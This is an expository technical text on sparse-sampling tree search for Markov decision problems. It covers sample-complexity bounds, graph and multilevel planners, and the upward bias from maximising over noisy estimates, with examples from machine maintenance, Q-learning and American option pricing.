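The theorem gives no guarantee at the widths people use in practice, perhaps five to fifty. For example, suppose the planner for the worn machine looks one step ahead and knows the exact value of every next state, as in the first section. If a fraction p of the sampled machines break, the estimated value is 72.78 − 27p for running the machine and 70.87 for servicing it, so the planner wrongly runs the machine whenever p is below 0.071.

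| Width C | Sampled breakdowns that lead to running | Probability of the wrong choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0 | 33% |
| 10 | 0 | 11% |
| 14 | 0 | 4% |
| 15 | 0 or 1 | 17% |
| 20 | 0 or 1 | 7% |
| 50 | 3 or fewer | 0.6% |

More samples do not always help. With 14 samples, one breakdown gives an estimated rate of 0.0714, just above the threshold of 0.071 at which the planner services the machine. With 15 samples, one breakdown gives 0.067, so the planner runs the machine. The extra sample raises the probability of a mistake from 4% to 17%. This jump comes from counting a rare event with few draws, and it shrinks as C grows. The owner cannot avoid it by choosing a favorable width, because finding the threshold requires the values that the planner is trying to estimate.

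A deeper tree adds noise from its lower levels. Three steps is the shortest horizon at which exact calculation gives the right answer. In a sampled tree of that depth, with C = 10 and zeros at the leaves, the planner runs the worn machine about 17% of the time instead of 11%. Running leads mostly to worn machines, which the tree overvalues. With two steps left, a worn machine is worth 10.08, but its sampled value averages 11.4 because taking the maximum over noisy estimates biases it upward. A later section covers this bias.

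Drawing fresh samples at every decision limits the long-run loss from sampling errors. Reusing samples saves computation when simulation is slow, but the lecture on online planning warns against it because its proof relies on new samples each time. With ten new draws at each visit, and again using exact values for the next states, the long-run loss from the worn state is about 1.2. An owner who always reuses the first ten draws has an 11% chance of running the worn machine every time, and the average loss is 2.3, about twice as much.

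### Making the tree smaller

Kearns and colleagues suggest sampling less at deeper levels, with C_i = γ^(2i) C samples per action at depth i. The smaller sample multiplies the standard error at depth i by 1/γ^i, but discounting multiplies that noise by γ^i before it reaches the root, so each level adds about the same amount of noise there.

Their description of the new running time as the square root of the old one is only roughly right. In the example above, the width falls from 5.5 × 10^10 at the root to about 4,000 at the bottom, and the number of nodes falls from 10^872 to 10^590, whereas the square root would be 10^436. The square root applies only to the factor Vmax²/λ² in C, and the number of actions and the bracket keep their full powers. The saving is smaller for short trees. For the three-step tree with C = 10, widths of 10, 8 and 7 reduce the maximum number of simulator calls from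 8,420 to 4,820.

Merging repeated states can save far more. If two nodes at the same level of the tree represent the same state, the planner keeps one of them, with its samples, and both parents use it. The three-step tree for the machine then needs at most 120 simulator calls instead of 8,420, because no level can contain more than three different states. Kearns and colleagues state that their guarantee still holds with this change. If a planner can reach only N₀ states, the tree has at most about N₀H nodes. If every action has only one possible outcome, one sample per action is enough and the tree grows as k^H.

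For the single machine, with R = 30 and ε = 1, the theorem uses the 112 steps from the previous section and a width of 9 × 10^13. Merging identical states reduces the number of simulator calls from about 10^1,600 to 5 × 10^16. At a billion calls per second, that would still take more than a year, although the problem can be solved with two linear equations. For the twenty machines, merging helps little at realistic widths, because two random draws from a million or more possible next states are rarely the same.

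The merged nodes must have the same number of steps left. In the three-step tree, a worn machine at depth one has two steps left and is worth 10.08, while at depth two it has one step left and is worth 9. A single node for both depths would have the wrong value for at least one of them. *Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT* (2026) calls the largest such difference the cross-depth gap. The planner can safely share sampled next states across depths if it recomputes their values for each number of steps left. The lecture's version of the algorithm does this, drawing a list of next states the first time it reaches a state and reusing that list throughout the tree.

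Merging saves more when paths meet more often. Leurent and Maillard (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Graph Search*, prove this for planners that expand the most promising nodes of a deterministic problem. Their bound on the loss is tighter than the bound for a tree when paths overlap, and the same when they don't. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports that, with 10,000 searches, exact merging avoided 0.18% of the neural-network evaluations and made the program 8% slower. Different orders of moves often lead to the same board, but a chess state also includes castling rights, en-passant rights, a move counter and the history that matters for repetition, and most apparent matches differed in one of these. The test used a randomly initialised network. A trained one would concentrate the search on fewer lines, so it might meet repeated positions more often.

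*Graph Sparse Sampling* (Lev-Yehudi and Indelman, 2026) removes the branching. All nodes at one level share one set of C next states, which the planner draws from a distribution it chooses. To estimate an action's value, the planner averages over the whole set, weighting each state by the probability of reaching it by that action divided by the probability of drawing it. Each further step then adds C sampled states instead of multiplying their number by kC. The planner must be able to compute or approximate the transition probabilities, which a simulator that only returns samples does not provide.

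The sampled states also have to cover where each action leads. Let d be the largest possible weight. If the planner rarely draws a state that some action makes likely, d is large and a few draws dominate the average. For finitely many actions and exact leaf values, Lev-Yehudi and Indelman prove that a width of order R²d²H⁴/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, makes a single choice at most ε worse than the best. The amount of computation is therefore polynomial in the horizon as long as d does not grow too fast with it, but it can still be very large. With two actions, 79 steps, R = 1, d = 2, ε = 1 and a 5% chance of failure, their formula gives 1.6 × 10^11 states per level, about 10^13 in all, and 4 × 10^24 weighted terms to sum.

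Lev-Yehudi and Indelman also tested much smaller graphs on three simulated control tasks. One was to steer a point in a rotating frame over 50 steps, with 512 states per level and 64 candidate actions per state. On this task, the method matched or beat two tree-search planners at every time limit tested. In a moon-landing task, its returns were high and stayed high as the graph grew, while the tree planners did best with short time limits and worse with longer ones. On a robot arm, it beat a simple controller at every graph size.

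These results are encouraging for the design, but they do not test the theorem. The graph method ran on a graphics processor and the tree planners ran on an ordinary processor, so the graph method drew more than six times as many samples in equal or less time. The program also used rules of thumb that the analysis does not cover, and the experiments did not isolate the effect of the horizon.

Sparse sampling also takes as many samples of a hopeless action as of a promising one. Kearns and colleagues expected that standard ways of pruning search trees would help. A later section covers methods that reallocate samples as results come in.

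### The hidden leaf

None of these savings removes the exponential growth in the worst case. Kearns and colleagues show this with the tree from the previous section, in which only one of the 2^H leaves, chosen at random, gives a reward. A simulator call anywhere else returns zero and doesn't help locate the reward, so a planner with only a simulator has to try a substantial share of the leaves, which takes on the order of 2^H calls. This growth comes entirely from the number of possible plans, and better averaging cannot help because each move always has the same outcome.

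The course's preceding lecture, *Online Planning*, extends the argument to any number of actions and gives a reward of 1 at every step once the planner reaches the hidden leaf. At γ = 0.9, a leaf 21 steps away has a discounted value of 10 × 0.9^21 = 1.09, so a planner that always misses it loses more than 1. With two actions there are 2^21 leaves, about 2.1 million, which a computer can check in moments, but with ten actions there are 10^21. At γ = 0.99 and two actions, a leaf 458 steps away is still worth more than 1, and there are about 10^138 leaves at that depth.

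For two actions, γ = 0.9 and a tolerated loss of 1, the hidden-leaf example proves that some problems need about two million calls, while sparse sampling needs 10^872 for its guarantee. Kearns and colleagues left open how much of that gap a better algorithm could close, a question for the next section.

The hidden leaf is an extreme case because the planner gets no information until it reaches the end. In most practical problems, the planner receives some reward along the way or has a rough estimate of a state's value. Either can show, long before the last step, that a branch is not worth following.

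## What accuracy costs in samples

The hidden leaf left a wide gap between the number of simulator calls some problems need and the number sparse sampling needs for its guarantee, but only for one choice of γ and tolerated loss. More generally, theorists ask how the number of calls grows as the tolerated error ε shrinks. The number is *polynomial* in 1/ε if it grows like (1/ε)^p for some fixed power p, so that every tenfold cut in ε multiplies it by 10^p. The bound that Kearns and colleagues proved grows faster than any polynomial, and in 1999 nobody knew whether a planner could do better in every problem.

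### Valuing one fixed policy

If the policy is fixed, the problem is easy. The planner simulates futures in which that policy makes every choice and averages their totals. Under the best policy, the discounted total from a good machine has a mean of 78.74 and a standard deviation of 6.7. A standard error of 1 therefore takes 45 simulated futures, 0.1 takes about 4,500 and 0.01 takes about 450,000. The number of futures needed for accuracy ε is of order 1/ε². The futures also have to get longer as ε shrinks, but that adds only a logarithmic factor to the total amount of simulation.

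The number of sampled futures needed for a given standard error depends on the standard deviation of the total reward, not on the number of states. Twenty good machines, each serviced whenever it is worn, have 3.5 billion joint states. Their combined total reward has a standard deviation of 30, so a standard error of 1 takes about 900 sampled futures.

Random sampling beats systematic methods here for the same reason it does in numerical integration, as Rust (1997) notes in *Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality*. To average a once-differentiable function of ten variables to within ε, a deterministic method may need on the order of (1/ε)^10 evaluations, while random sampling needs on the order of 1/ε², regardless of the number of variables.

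### Why choosing costs more

The reward from one simulated future under a fixed policy is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the policy's value, so averaging many of them cancels the noise. But the maximum of several noisy estimates is too high on average, as in the three-step tree, and averaging many such maxima does not remove the excess.

Sparse sampling deals with this by making every estimate accurate before taking the maximum. The number of draws per node grows as 1/ε², and the depth H grows with the logarithm of 1/ε. Leaving out constants and the number of actions, the cost at γ = 0.9 is roughly:

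| Error, as a fraction of the largest value | Steps | Draws per node | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 22 | 10^2 | 10^44 |
| 0.01 | 44 | 10^4 | 10^176 |
| 0.001 | 66 | 10^6 | 10^396 |

The first tenfold cut in ε multiplies the number of samples by 10^132, and the next multiplies it by 10^220. A sample count of this form, (1/ε) raised to a multiple of log(1/ε), is called *quasi-polynomial*. To keep the count polynomial, an algorithm has to avoid increasing the number of draws per node at every level at once.

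### Sampling the states once

Rust, who also built the bus-engine model, replaced the tree with a single random set of states, drawn uniformly from all possible states and kept for the whole calculation. His method runs value iteration on this set alone, weighting each sampled state by the probability density of moving to it and rescaling the weights to add up to 1. The same update gives the value of any state outside the set. The planner needs a formula for the transition density, since a simulator that only returns draws cannot supply the weights.

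Rust proved that the work grows only polynomially with the number of state variables when the number of actions is finite. No such result is possible in general when actions are continuous, because even a one-period decision is then an arbitrary optimisation problem, and random search does not remove the curse of dimensionality from such problems.

The proof needs the transition density to stay below a polynomial in the number of variables. Rust introduced this bound as a notational convenience, but Bray (2022), in *A Comment on “Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality”*, showed that the argument fails without it and that the bound excludes most problems. Suppose each of twenty machines has a wear level between 0 and 1, and its next level is drawn independently and uniformly from an interval of length 0.1. The density is then 10 for each machine and 10^20 for all twenty.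 A state drawn uniformly has one chance in 10^20 of being reachable in the next step, so a sample of any practical size will almost certainly contain no reachable states.

If the joint density of a thousand variables had to stay below 1,000³, at most nine of them could move like this. Bray proves more generally that only about log(d) of d state variables may depend meaningfully on past states and actions, and the rest must behave almost like fresh uniform noise. For problems in that class, the number of sampled states in Bray's proof grows as 1/ε⁴, and the exponent does not depend on γ.

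In Lev-Yehudi and Indelman's graph method, the largest weight plays the same role as Rust's density limit. The planner can keep this weight small by choosing where to draw the shared states, if it can roughly predict where the actions lead.

### Separating noise from bias

The tree itself can also be built with fewer samples. Suppose a node averages over a hundred sampled next states, all different. Sparse sampling gives each of them a hundred draws of its own. Most of that work is wasted, because the parent's average is already noisy from the choice of the hundred states. If each child returned a noisy but unbiased value, the parent's averaging would shrink that noise too, but averaging cannot remove bias.

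*TrailBlazer*, an algorithm first presented in 2016 by Grill, Valko and Munos (2026), in *Blazing the trails before beating the path*, therefore passes two numbers down the tree. One is the bias that the estimate may have. The other, m, sets its noise, which may be as large as that of an average of m independent draws. The algorithm treats the two kinds of node differently:

1. At a node where chance decides, it takes m draws of the next state. It calls each distinct state with its own m, equal to the number of times that state came up, and with a slightly larger permitted bias.
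2. At a node where the planner decides, it samples the actions more and more precisely, dropping any action that is clearly worse. Once one action is left, it calls that action again with the original m and the original permitted bias.
3. Once the permitted bias reaches half the largest possible value, it returns the midpoint of the possible values without sampling.

A state that came up once thus needs a single noisy estimate, plus enough extra samples to find its best action. The number of extra samples depends on the action gap, since telling two actions apart takes samples in proportion to 1/gap², however small ε is. Grill and colleagues prove that if the gap is above some fixed size at every node that matters, the total number of samples is of order 1/ε², apart from logarithms. That is the same rate as for a fixed policy, even with infinitely many possible next states.

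The machine satisfies the condition, since its gaps are always 3.49 or 7.87. But the constants are so large that, even with the machine's rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the published confidence widths require more than a billion draws of each action at a single node to separate running from servicing.

The 1/ε² rate also holds when gaps vanish, provided the probability of reaching a state with a gap below x falls faster than x² as x shrinks. A common kind of problem fails this condition. In the bus-engine model with continuous mileage, for example, the gap is zero at the replacement threshold and grows about linearly on either side. The probability of landing where the gap is below x is therefore proportional to x, which falls too slowly.

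Without any condition on the gaps, TrailBlazer still needs only polynomially many samples if each action has at most B possible next states. With k actions, the power is at most ln(kB)/ln(1/γ), or 2 if that is larger. For two actions and two next states at γ = 0.9, this is 13.2, compared with 15.2 for the best earlier bound, from sampling all branches equally. If every action has only one possible outcome, the power falls to 6.6, matching the lower bound from the hidden-leaf example. If the number of next states is unlimited and the gaps vanish, the bound can be infinite.

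### Spending less on late corrections

Beck, Jentzen and colleagues (2023), in *Nonlinear Monte Carlo methods with polynomial runtime for Bellman equations*, removed the condition on gaps and the limit on next states. They start from value iteration, which produces a series of approximations Q₀, Q₁, Q₂ and so on. Let Q₀ be the immediate reward. The nth approximation is then a sum of one starting term and n − 1 corrections:

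Q_n(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[max Q₀] + γ E[max Q₁ − max Q₀] + … + γ E[max Q_(n−1) − max Q_(n−2)]

where each maximum is over the actions in the next state and E averages over next states. All the middle terms cancel, so nothing has changed except how the planner can estimate the sum. Late corrections are expensive to calculate for any one next state, because they look many steps ahead. But they are small and vary little, so a few draws are enough. The starting term varies most, and each draw of it needs only an immediate reward.

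The worn machine shows how fast the variation can disappear. If the owner runs it, the next state is worn or broken. With exact values for both, the terms are:

| Term | If still worn | If broken | Standard deviation | Draws for a standard error of 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| start | 9 | −30 | 15.6 | 24,336 |
| correction 1 | 1.08 | 9 | 3.17 | 1,004 |
| correction 2 | 6.78 | 7.86 | 0.43 | 19 |
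| correction 3 and later | equal | equal | 0 | 1 |

Averaging ten-step values directly would take 14,400 draws, each requiring a ten-step calculation. The corrections stop varying here because the owner services a worn machine or repairs a broken one, and either way has a good machine next.

In practice the planner does not know these values and has to estimate each of them by the same method, so the corrections are noisy too. Beck and colleagues take M^(n−l) draws for the term at level l, where M is a constant independent of ε. If M is large enough, each extra level multiplies the error by a factor α below 1 and the number of samples by at most 3M. The number of samples is therefore polynomial in 1/ε, with exponent ln(3M)/ln(1/α). There can be any number of states, and the planner needs only a simulator.

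This answers the question from 1999 for a fixed number of actions, bounded rewards and a discount factor bounded away from 1. For two actions and γ = 0.9, the smallest power the formula gives is about 137, when M is near 80,000. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a tolerated long-run loss of 1, the root estimates need a root-mean-square error of 0.05. The bound on the number of draws is then about 10^339, which is far below the 10^872 of sparse sampling but still useless as a guarantee. Beck and colleagues warn that the method may be impractical when the discount factor is close to 1.

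The fixed number of actions also matters, because the required M grows with its square. Multilevel methods of this type came from continuous-time equations, where earlier proofs had shown that they escape the curse of dimensionality under certain smoothness conditions. Hutzenthaler and Nguyen (2025), in *Full history recursive multilevel Picard approximations suffer from the curse of dimensionality*, prove that these methods do not escape it for one equation from stochastic control. This does not contradict Beck and colleagues, because a maximum over a fixed list of actions never changes by more than the largest change in any single entry, and the control equation lacks the corresponding property.

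### Smoothing the maximum

Another way to reduce the number of samples is to change the problem by adding an *entropy bonus*, an extra reward, scaled by a number τ, for choosing actions at random. The bonus turns the maximum in the Bellman equation into a smooth function, τ times the logarithm of the average of exp(Q/τ) over the actions. A smooth function is nearly linear over short distances, so a planner that knows the action values to within √ε can approximate it by a straight line with an error of order ε. The *SmoothCruiser* algorithm uses this to plan with about 1/ε⁴ samples when there are finitely many actions. In the simulations of *Planning in entropy-regularized Markov decision processes and games* (2026), it needed far fewer samples than sparse sampling when the bonus was large, but had no advantage when the bonus was small.

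With a continuous range of actions, the planner has to sample actions as well as next states. The logarithm of an average over K sampled actions is biased by an amount of order 1/K, so K must grow as ε shrinks, at every level of the recursion. The telescoping in *Efficient Learning for Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes via Multilevel Monte Carlo* (Meunier, Reisinger and Zhang, 2025) reduces the number of samples for such a recursion to about its cube root, but the number is still quasi-polynomial.

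They then replace the biased inner estimate with an unbiased one. To compute it, they draw a random number of actions, usually few and occasionally many. They take the difference between the estimate from the whole sample and the average of the estimates from its two halves, divide it by the probability of drawing that sample size, and add the value of one more sampled action. The average of many such estimates approaches the exact value. Each estimate takes six actions on average at one of the settings tested, and this number does not grow as ε shrinks. The total number of samples becomes polynomial and does not depend on the number of states or actions.

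The proofs assume that γL is below 1, where L measures how much the smoothed maximum can amplify errors. For the biased estimate, L is e raised to the range of possible values divided by τ. The best policy under the bonus is at most L times as likely to choose one action as another. At γ = 0.9, L must be below 1.11, so with two actions the policy chooses the better one at most 53% of the time. For the machine, τ would have to exceed 3,800, while the gap in the worn state is 3.49. The unbiased estimate has a different L, which is always above 1. Meunier and colleagues show that its condition holds when γ is small enough, but leave open whether a larger bonus also helps.

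They tested both estimates on a control task with 20 state and 20 action dimensions, at γ = 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, with 20 runs per setting. At γ = 0.4, the error of the unbiased estimate fell as a power of computing time, as predicted, while the error of the biased estimate levelled off. At γ = 0.5, the unbiased estimate became unstable as levels were added when it sampled 4.4 actions on average, but stayed stable with six. They chose small discount factors to keep the running time feasible. By the usual rule of thumb, γ = 0.6 corresponds to a horizon of 2.5 steps, so the experiment provides little evidence about long-run planning.

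### What "polynomial" hides

The results rest on different assumptions, and the powers of 1/ε differ widely. For two actions, leaving out constants and logarithms:

| Result | What it requires | Power at γ = 0.9 | Power at γ = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| one fixed policy | a simulator | 2 | 2 |
| random grid (Rust, Bray) | a formula for the transition density; nearly all state variables like fresh noise | 4, in sampled states | 4, in sampled states |
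| TrailBlazer (Grill and colleagues) | a simulator; action gaps above a fixed size | 2 | 2 |
| TrailBlazer, any gaps | a simulator; two possible next states per action | 13.2 | 138 |
| telescoping (Beck and colleagues) | a simulator; bounded rewards | 137 | 1,955 |
| SmoothCruiser | a simulator; an entropy bonus of fixed size | 4 | 4 |
| unbiased telescoping (Meunier and colleagues) | a simulator; an entropy bonus; γL below 1 | finite if the condition holds | finite if the condition holds |
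| hidden leaf (lower bound) | any method that has only a simulator | 6.6 | 69 |

The rows with powers below 6.6 are consistent with the last row because their assumptions rule out the hidden-leaf example or change its value. Moves in that example are deterministic, so they have no bounded density. Its action gaps near the root shrink toward zero as the leaf moves further away. With an entropy bonus, the best policy chooses almost at random when the hidden reward is small compared with the bonus, and a random policy almost never finds the leaf.

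The lower bound depends on γ because γ sets how many steps ahead a reward can still matter. At γ = 0.9, halving ε adds 6.6 steps. With two actions, each step doubles the number of plans, so the number of samples needed rises by a factor of about 96. At γ = 0.99, halving ε adds 69 steps and multiplies the number of samples by about 6 × 10^20. This growth is unavoidable for any algorithm that handles every problem through a simulator. Even with a "polynomial" guarantee, ten times the accuracy at γ = 0.99 therefore takes at least about 10^69 times as many samples. For γ = 0.9, two actions and unlimited next states, the results above place the true power of 1/ε between 6.6 and 137.

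All the tree methods need sample counts like this in exchange for bounds that don't depend on the number of states. A planner that samples every state can reach the same accuracy with far fewer draws. Rawat gives the number of draws as the number of states times the number of actions, divided by (1 − γ)³ε². For two actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, that is about 800,000 draws per state. The telescoping bound is 10^339 draws, so sampling every state guarantees this accuracy with fewer draws until the problem has about 10^333 states, or some 700 three-state machines. As with the buses, the planner would run out of memory long before the problem got that large.

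## Correcting for the choice of the largest estimate

The recursive planners described above all take a maximum over noisy estimates, which biases the result upward, and they use most of their samples to keep that bias small. A planner can instead accept some noise and correct the bias, or at least bound it. Decision analysts, option pricers and reinforcement-learning researchers each found ways to do this, largely independently.

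### Why the largest estimate is too high

Suppose two actions are equally good and each has an unbiased estimate with standard error 1. The larger estimate equals the average of the two plus half the distance between them. The average is unbiased, but the distance is never negative. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, it averages 1.13, so the winning estimate is too high by 0.56 on average. The excess grows slowly with the number of equally good actions:

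| Actions | Average excess of the largest estimate, in standard errors |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

If one action is clearly better, it usually has the largest estimate anyway, and the excess is smaller. In the sampled three-step tree, the estimated value of a worn machine with two steps left averaged 11.43 with ten draws, while the true value is 10.08. Servicing the machine is worth exactly 9, so when unlucky draws push the estimate for running it below 9, the planner switches to servicing and records 9, but nothing similar limits the lucky draws. The excess falls from 1.35 with ten draws to 0.18 with 100 and about 0.001 with 1,000, because by then the standard error is well below the gap of 1.08 between the two actions.

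### How the bias moves up the tree

Averaging over the children passes their bias to the parent node. With three steps left, running a worn machine is worth 12.48. The machine survives four times in five and reaches the overvalued state, so with ten draws per action the estimate is too high by 0.9 × 0.8 × 1.35 = 0.97 on average. Servicing leads to a good machine, where running beats servicing by so much that no set of draws can reverse the order, so the estimate for servicing has no upward bias. The average estimated gap between the two actions is therefore 3.41, when the true gap is 4.38.

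Reesor, Whitehead and Davison (2010), in *Enhanced Convergence Results for Stochastic Tree Estimators*, split the bias at each layer into a local part, from the maximum taken there, and a part inherited from the layers below. The local part comes mostly from states where two actions are nearly tied, as Marshall (2012) explains in *Valuation of Multiple Exercise Options*. With M draws per action, the fraction of states close enough to a tie for noise to matter is roughly 1/√M, and the typical error in each of them is also about 1/√M, so the local bias is of order 1/M. Doubling M halves the local bias but makes a tree with H layers 2^H times as large.

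Reesor and colleagues estimate the local bias inside the simulation and subtract it. If the two actions' estimated values differ by d, and that difference has standard error s, they subtract

|d| × Φ(−|d|/s)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If two of ten simulated worn machines break, running looks better than servicing by 1.08, s is 4.7 and the correction is 0.44. Over all possible samples, it cuts the average excess at this node from 1.35 to 0.84. It fails when no simulated machine breaks, because s is then zero and the planner subtracts nothing from an estimate that is 7 too high. Option prices vary more smoothly than breakdowns, and Marshall reports tests on options in which the corrected estimates were always better than the uncorrected ones, whatever the sample size or number of exercise dates.

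### The optimizer's curse

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. A firm that estimates the value of several projects and funds the one with the highest estimate will on average be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. The expected disappointment is zero for a project fixed in advance, as Ben-Haim (2020) points out in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, so the firm's disappointment comes only from selecting the highest estimate.

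Smith and Winkler simulated three alternatives with evenly spaced true values and estimates with standard error 1. A consultant noticed that their published figures for the disappointment were wrong, and Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced them in *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”*.

| Spacing of true values | Expected disappointment, corrected | As first published | Probability of choosing the best |
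| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.98 |

According to the correction, the withdrawn figures came from an error in the simulation model. They closely match the excess of the winning estimate over the true value of the *best* alternative. Disappointment is instead the excess over the true value of the alternative actually chosen, which may be worse. At a spacing of 1, the two quantities differ by 0.32, which is the average value lost by choosing wrongly. Disappointment splits the same way for the owner who makes ten draws for a worn machine and knows the exact values of the next states. The winning estimate is 0.21 above the value of the best action and 0.58 above the value of the chosen one, and the difference of 0.37 is the average loss per visit.

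Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, describes the same problem in decision trees that alternate chance and choice. Successive maxima can be combined into one, as can successive averages, but alternating maxima and averages have to be computed in order, and noise enters at each choice. Gelman stresses that the decisions may be sensible given the information available. The mistake is to report the winning estimates as the value of the tree.

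### Choosing with one sample and valuing with another

The bias arises because the same lucky draws both select an action and set its estimated value. The *double estimator* uses separate draws for selection and estimation. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) splits the samples into two independent sets, A and B, picks the action with the highest average in A and reports that action's average in B. Since B played no part in the choice, its average is an unbiased estimate of the chosen action's true value. That value cannot exceed the best action's value, so the result is never too high on average. It is too low on average whenever an inferior action might be chosen, and unbiased when all actions are equally good, which is when the single estimator is most biased.

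Splitting the samples also makes the choice noisier, so double estimation doesn't always reduce the error. If the owner of the worn machine uses five of the ten draws to choose and the other five to estimate the value of that choice, the probability of choosing to run rises from 11% to 33%. The double estimate is then 1.14 too low on average, while the single estimate was 0.21 too high.

Van Hasselt applied the idea to Q-learning, which learns action values from experience. After each step, Q-learning moves the estimate for the action taken towards the reward received plus γ times the largest estimate in the next state. The excess in that maximum becomes part of the stored estimate, which is then used in later maxima. If every update added a constant excess b, the estimates would settle b/(1 − γ) too high, which is 20b at γ = 0.95.

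In his roulette experiment, a player repeatedly either places one of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all with an expected loss of 5.3 cents, or walks away with $0. The best policy is to walk away, so a single bet is worth about −$0.05. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, Q-learning valued each bet at between $22.63 and $22.67 when it weighted each new observation by one over the number of observations so far. With a weight that declined more slowly, it still valued the bets at about $9.60. Double Q-learning, which keeps two tables of estimates and uses each to value the action chosen by the other, got close to the right values much sooner.

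The second experiment was a small grid in which each move earned −12 or +10 with equal probability, and reaching the goal earned 5. Double Q-learning collected much more reward than Q-learning because it ranked the actions better, but after 10,000 steps its estimate for the starting state was hardly closer than Q-learning's to the true value of 0.36.

Underestimation can also harm learning. *On The Estimation Bias In Double Q-learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows that when the updates are approximate, the downward bias can create several stable solutions that are not optimal, and learning may stop at one of them. Double estimation has not eliminated overestimation either, which *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) still describes as pervasive in reinforcement learning.

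### A high and a low estimate for the same option

An *American option* gives its holder the right to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price on any date up to its expiry. On each date the holder compares the payoff from exercising now with the expected value of keeping the option, so pricing it is a Markov decision problem with two actions. In *Pricing American-style securities using simulation*, Broadie and Glasserman (1997) simulate a random tree of prices with b branches at each date, much as in sparse sampling, and calculate two estimates of the option's price from it.

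The high estimate averages all b branches to get the value of keeping the option and takes the larger of that and the exercise payoff. The same branches thus serve for choosing and for valuing, so the planner tends to keep the option just when the simulated payoffs happen to be high. Woo, Liu and Choi (2018) note that option pricers call this look-ahead bias. The low estimate works as follows:

1. Set one branch aside and average the others.
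2. If that average is below the exercise payoff, record the exercise payoff. Otherwise record the value on the branch set aside.
3. Repeat with each branch set aside in turn, and average the b recorded values.

Broadie, Glasserman and Jain (1997), in *Enhanced Monte Carlo Estimates for American Option Prices*, work through a tree with b = 3 for an option to buy a stock at 100, exercisable now, in six months or in a year. At one six-month node the stock stands at 105.67, so exercising pays 5.67. The three branches lead to final payoffs of 12.66, 0 and 8.41, and six months of interest multiplies them by 0.975. Their discounted average is 6.85, which is more than 5.67, so the high estimate at this node is 6.85. For the low estimate:

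| Payoff on the branch set aside | Discounted average of the other two | Decision | Recorded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12.66 | 4.10 | exercise | 5.67 |
| 0 | 10.27 | keep | 0 |
| 8.41 | 6.17 | keep | 8.20 |

The recorded values average 4.62. The payoff of 12.66 is not included in this average because the other two branches favour exercising. At each of the other two six-month nodes, the high and low estimates are equal, at 3.31 for one node and 2.62 for the other. Discounting and averaging the values at the three nodes gives a high estimate of 4.16 today and a low estimate of 3.43.

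The estimate from a single tree is very noisy, so the planner averages over many trees. Broadie and colleagues priced an option on the larger of two stocks, with four exercise dates, using 100 trees with 50 branches per node. They also ran a version with *Latin hypercube sampling*, which divides the range of each random input into equal slices and draws once from each, so that the branches represent the distribution more evenly. Both versions took about the same computing time, and both used the known price of a simpler option to reduce noise. The true price, computed on a fine numerical grid, was 9.358.

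| Branches | Low estimate (standard error) | High estimate (standard error) | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| independent | 9.317 (0.014) | 9.419 (0.009) | 9.295 to 9.435 |
| Latin hypercube | 9.354 (0.004) | 9.364 (0.004) | 9.348 to 9.370 |

The interval runs from 1.645 standard errors below the low estimate to 1.645 above the high one. It is *conservative*: it contains the true price at least 90% of the time, because the biases only make it wider. An ordinary interval around the high estimate alone would run from 9.404 to 9.434 and miss the true price, and using more trees would only narrow it around the wrong value.

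Better averaging would not remove the bias completely. Boyle, Broadie and Glasserman (1997) report that no estimator in a large class is unbiased for this price. The two estimates converge to the true price as the number of branches b grows, but with four exercise dates the work grows as b^3. Doubling the number of branches therefore multiplies the work by eight, while doubling the number of trees only doubles it.

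The *stochastic mesh* avoids this growth. In *A Stochastic Mesh Method for Pricing High-Dimensional American Options*, also first circulated in 1997, Broadie and Glasserman let all nodes on one date share one set of weighted samples, as Lev-Yehudi and Indelman's graphs later did. The mesh gives the high estimate. For the low one, they simulate fresh price paths and exercise when the payoff is at least the mesh's estimate of the value of holding the option. The average payoff on those paths is an unbiased estimate of what this rule earns, which is at most what the best rule earns. The computation grows linearly with the number of exercise dates and quadratically with the number of mesh points.

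### When the bias changes the choice

The bias of the final maximum, at the root, does not affect the choice, because the planner has already picked the action by then and only reports its value wrongly. Bias lower down does not affect the choice either if it raises the estimates of all the root actions by the same amount. In the worn machine example it raises them unequally, because only running leads to a state with a near tie.

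A wrong value can matter even when the ranking is right. An owner deciding whether to buy the machine at all compares its estimated value with its price, so an inflated estimate favours buying. In roulette, the player compares the value of betting with that of walking away, which is exactly zero and has no noise. Q-learning overvalued the 170 bets almost equally, so their order hardly changed, but betting looked better than walking away. A player who trusted the estimates would bet for ever and lose about $1.05 in discounted terms.

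Unequal sampling has a similar effect. Suppose one action has a true value of 0.5 and 100 draws, while nine others each have a true value of 0 and 4 draws. Every draw has a standard deviation of 1. The estimates for the nine each have a standard error of 0.5, and the largest of them averages 0.74. A planner who takes the highest estimate picks the best action only 22% of the time, because the other actions are numerous and their estimates vary widely.

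### Shrinking noisy estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to start from a *prior*, a probability distribution for the true values before any sampling, and pull each estimate towards it. If the true values are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation τ, and an estimate x has standard error s, the expected true value given x is

m + (x − m) × τ²/(τ² + s²).

With ten actions and τ = s = 1, the largest estimate averages 2.18 above m, but the true value of that action averages only 1.09 above it. The formula halves the estimate's distance from m, which brings the average down to 1.09 as well. If we choose the action with the highest shrunken estimate, its true value therefore no longer falls short of its estimate on average.

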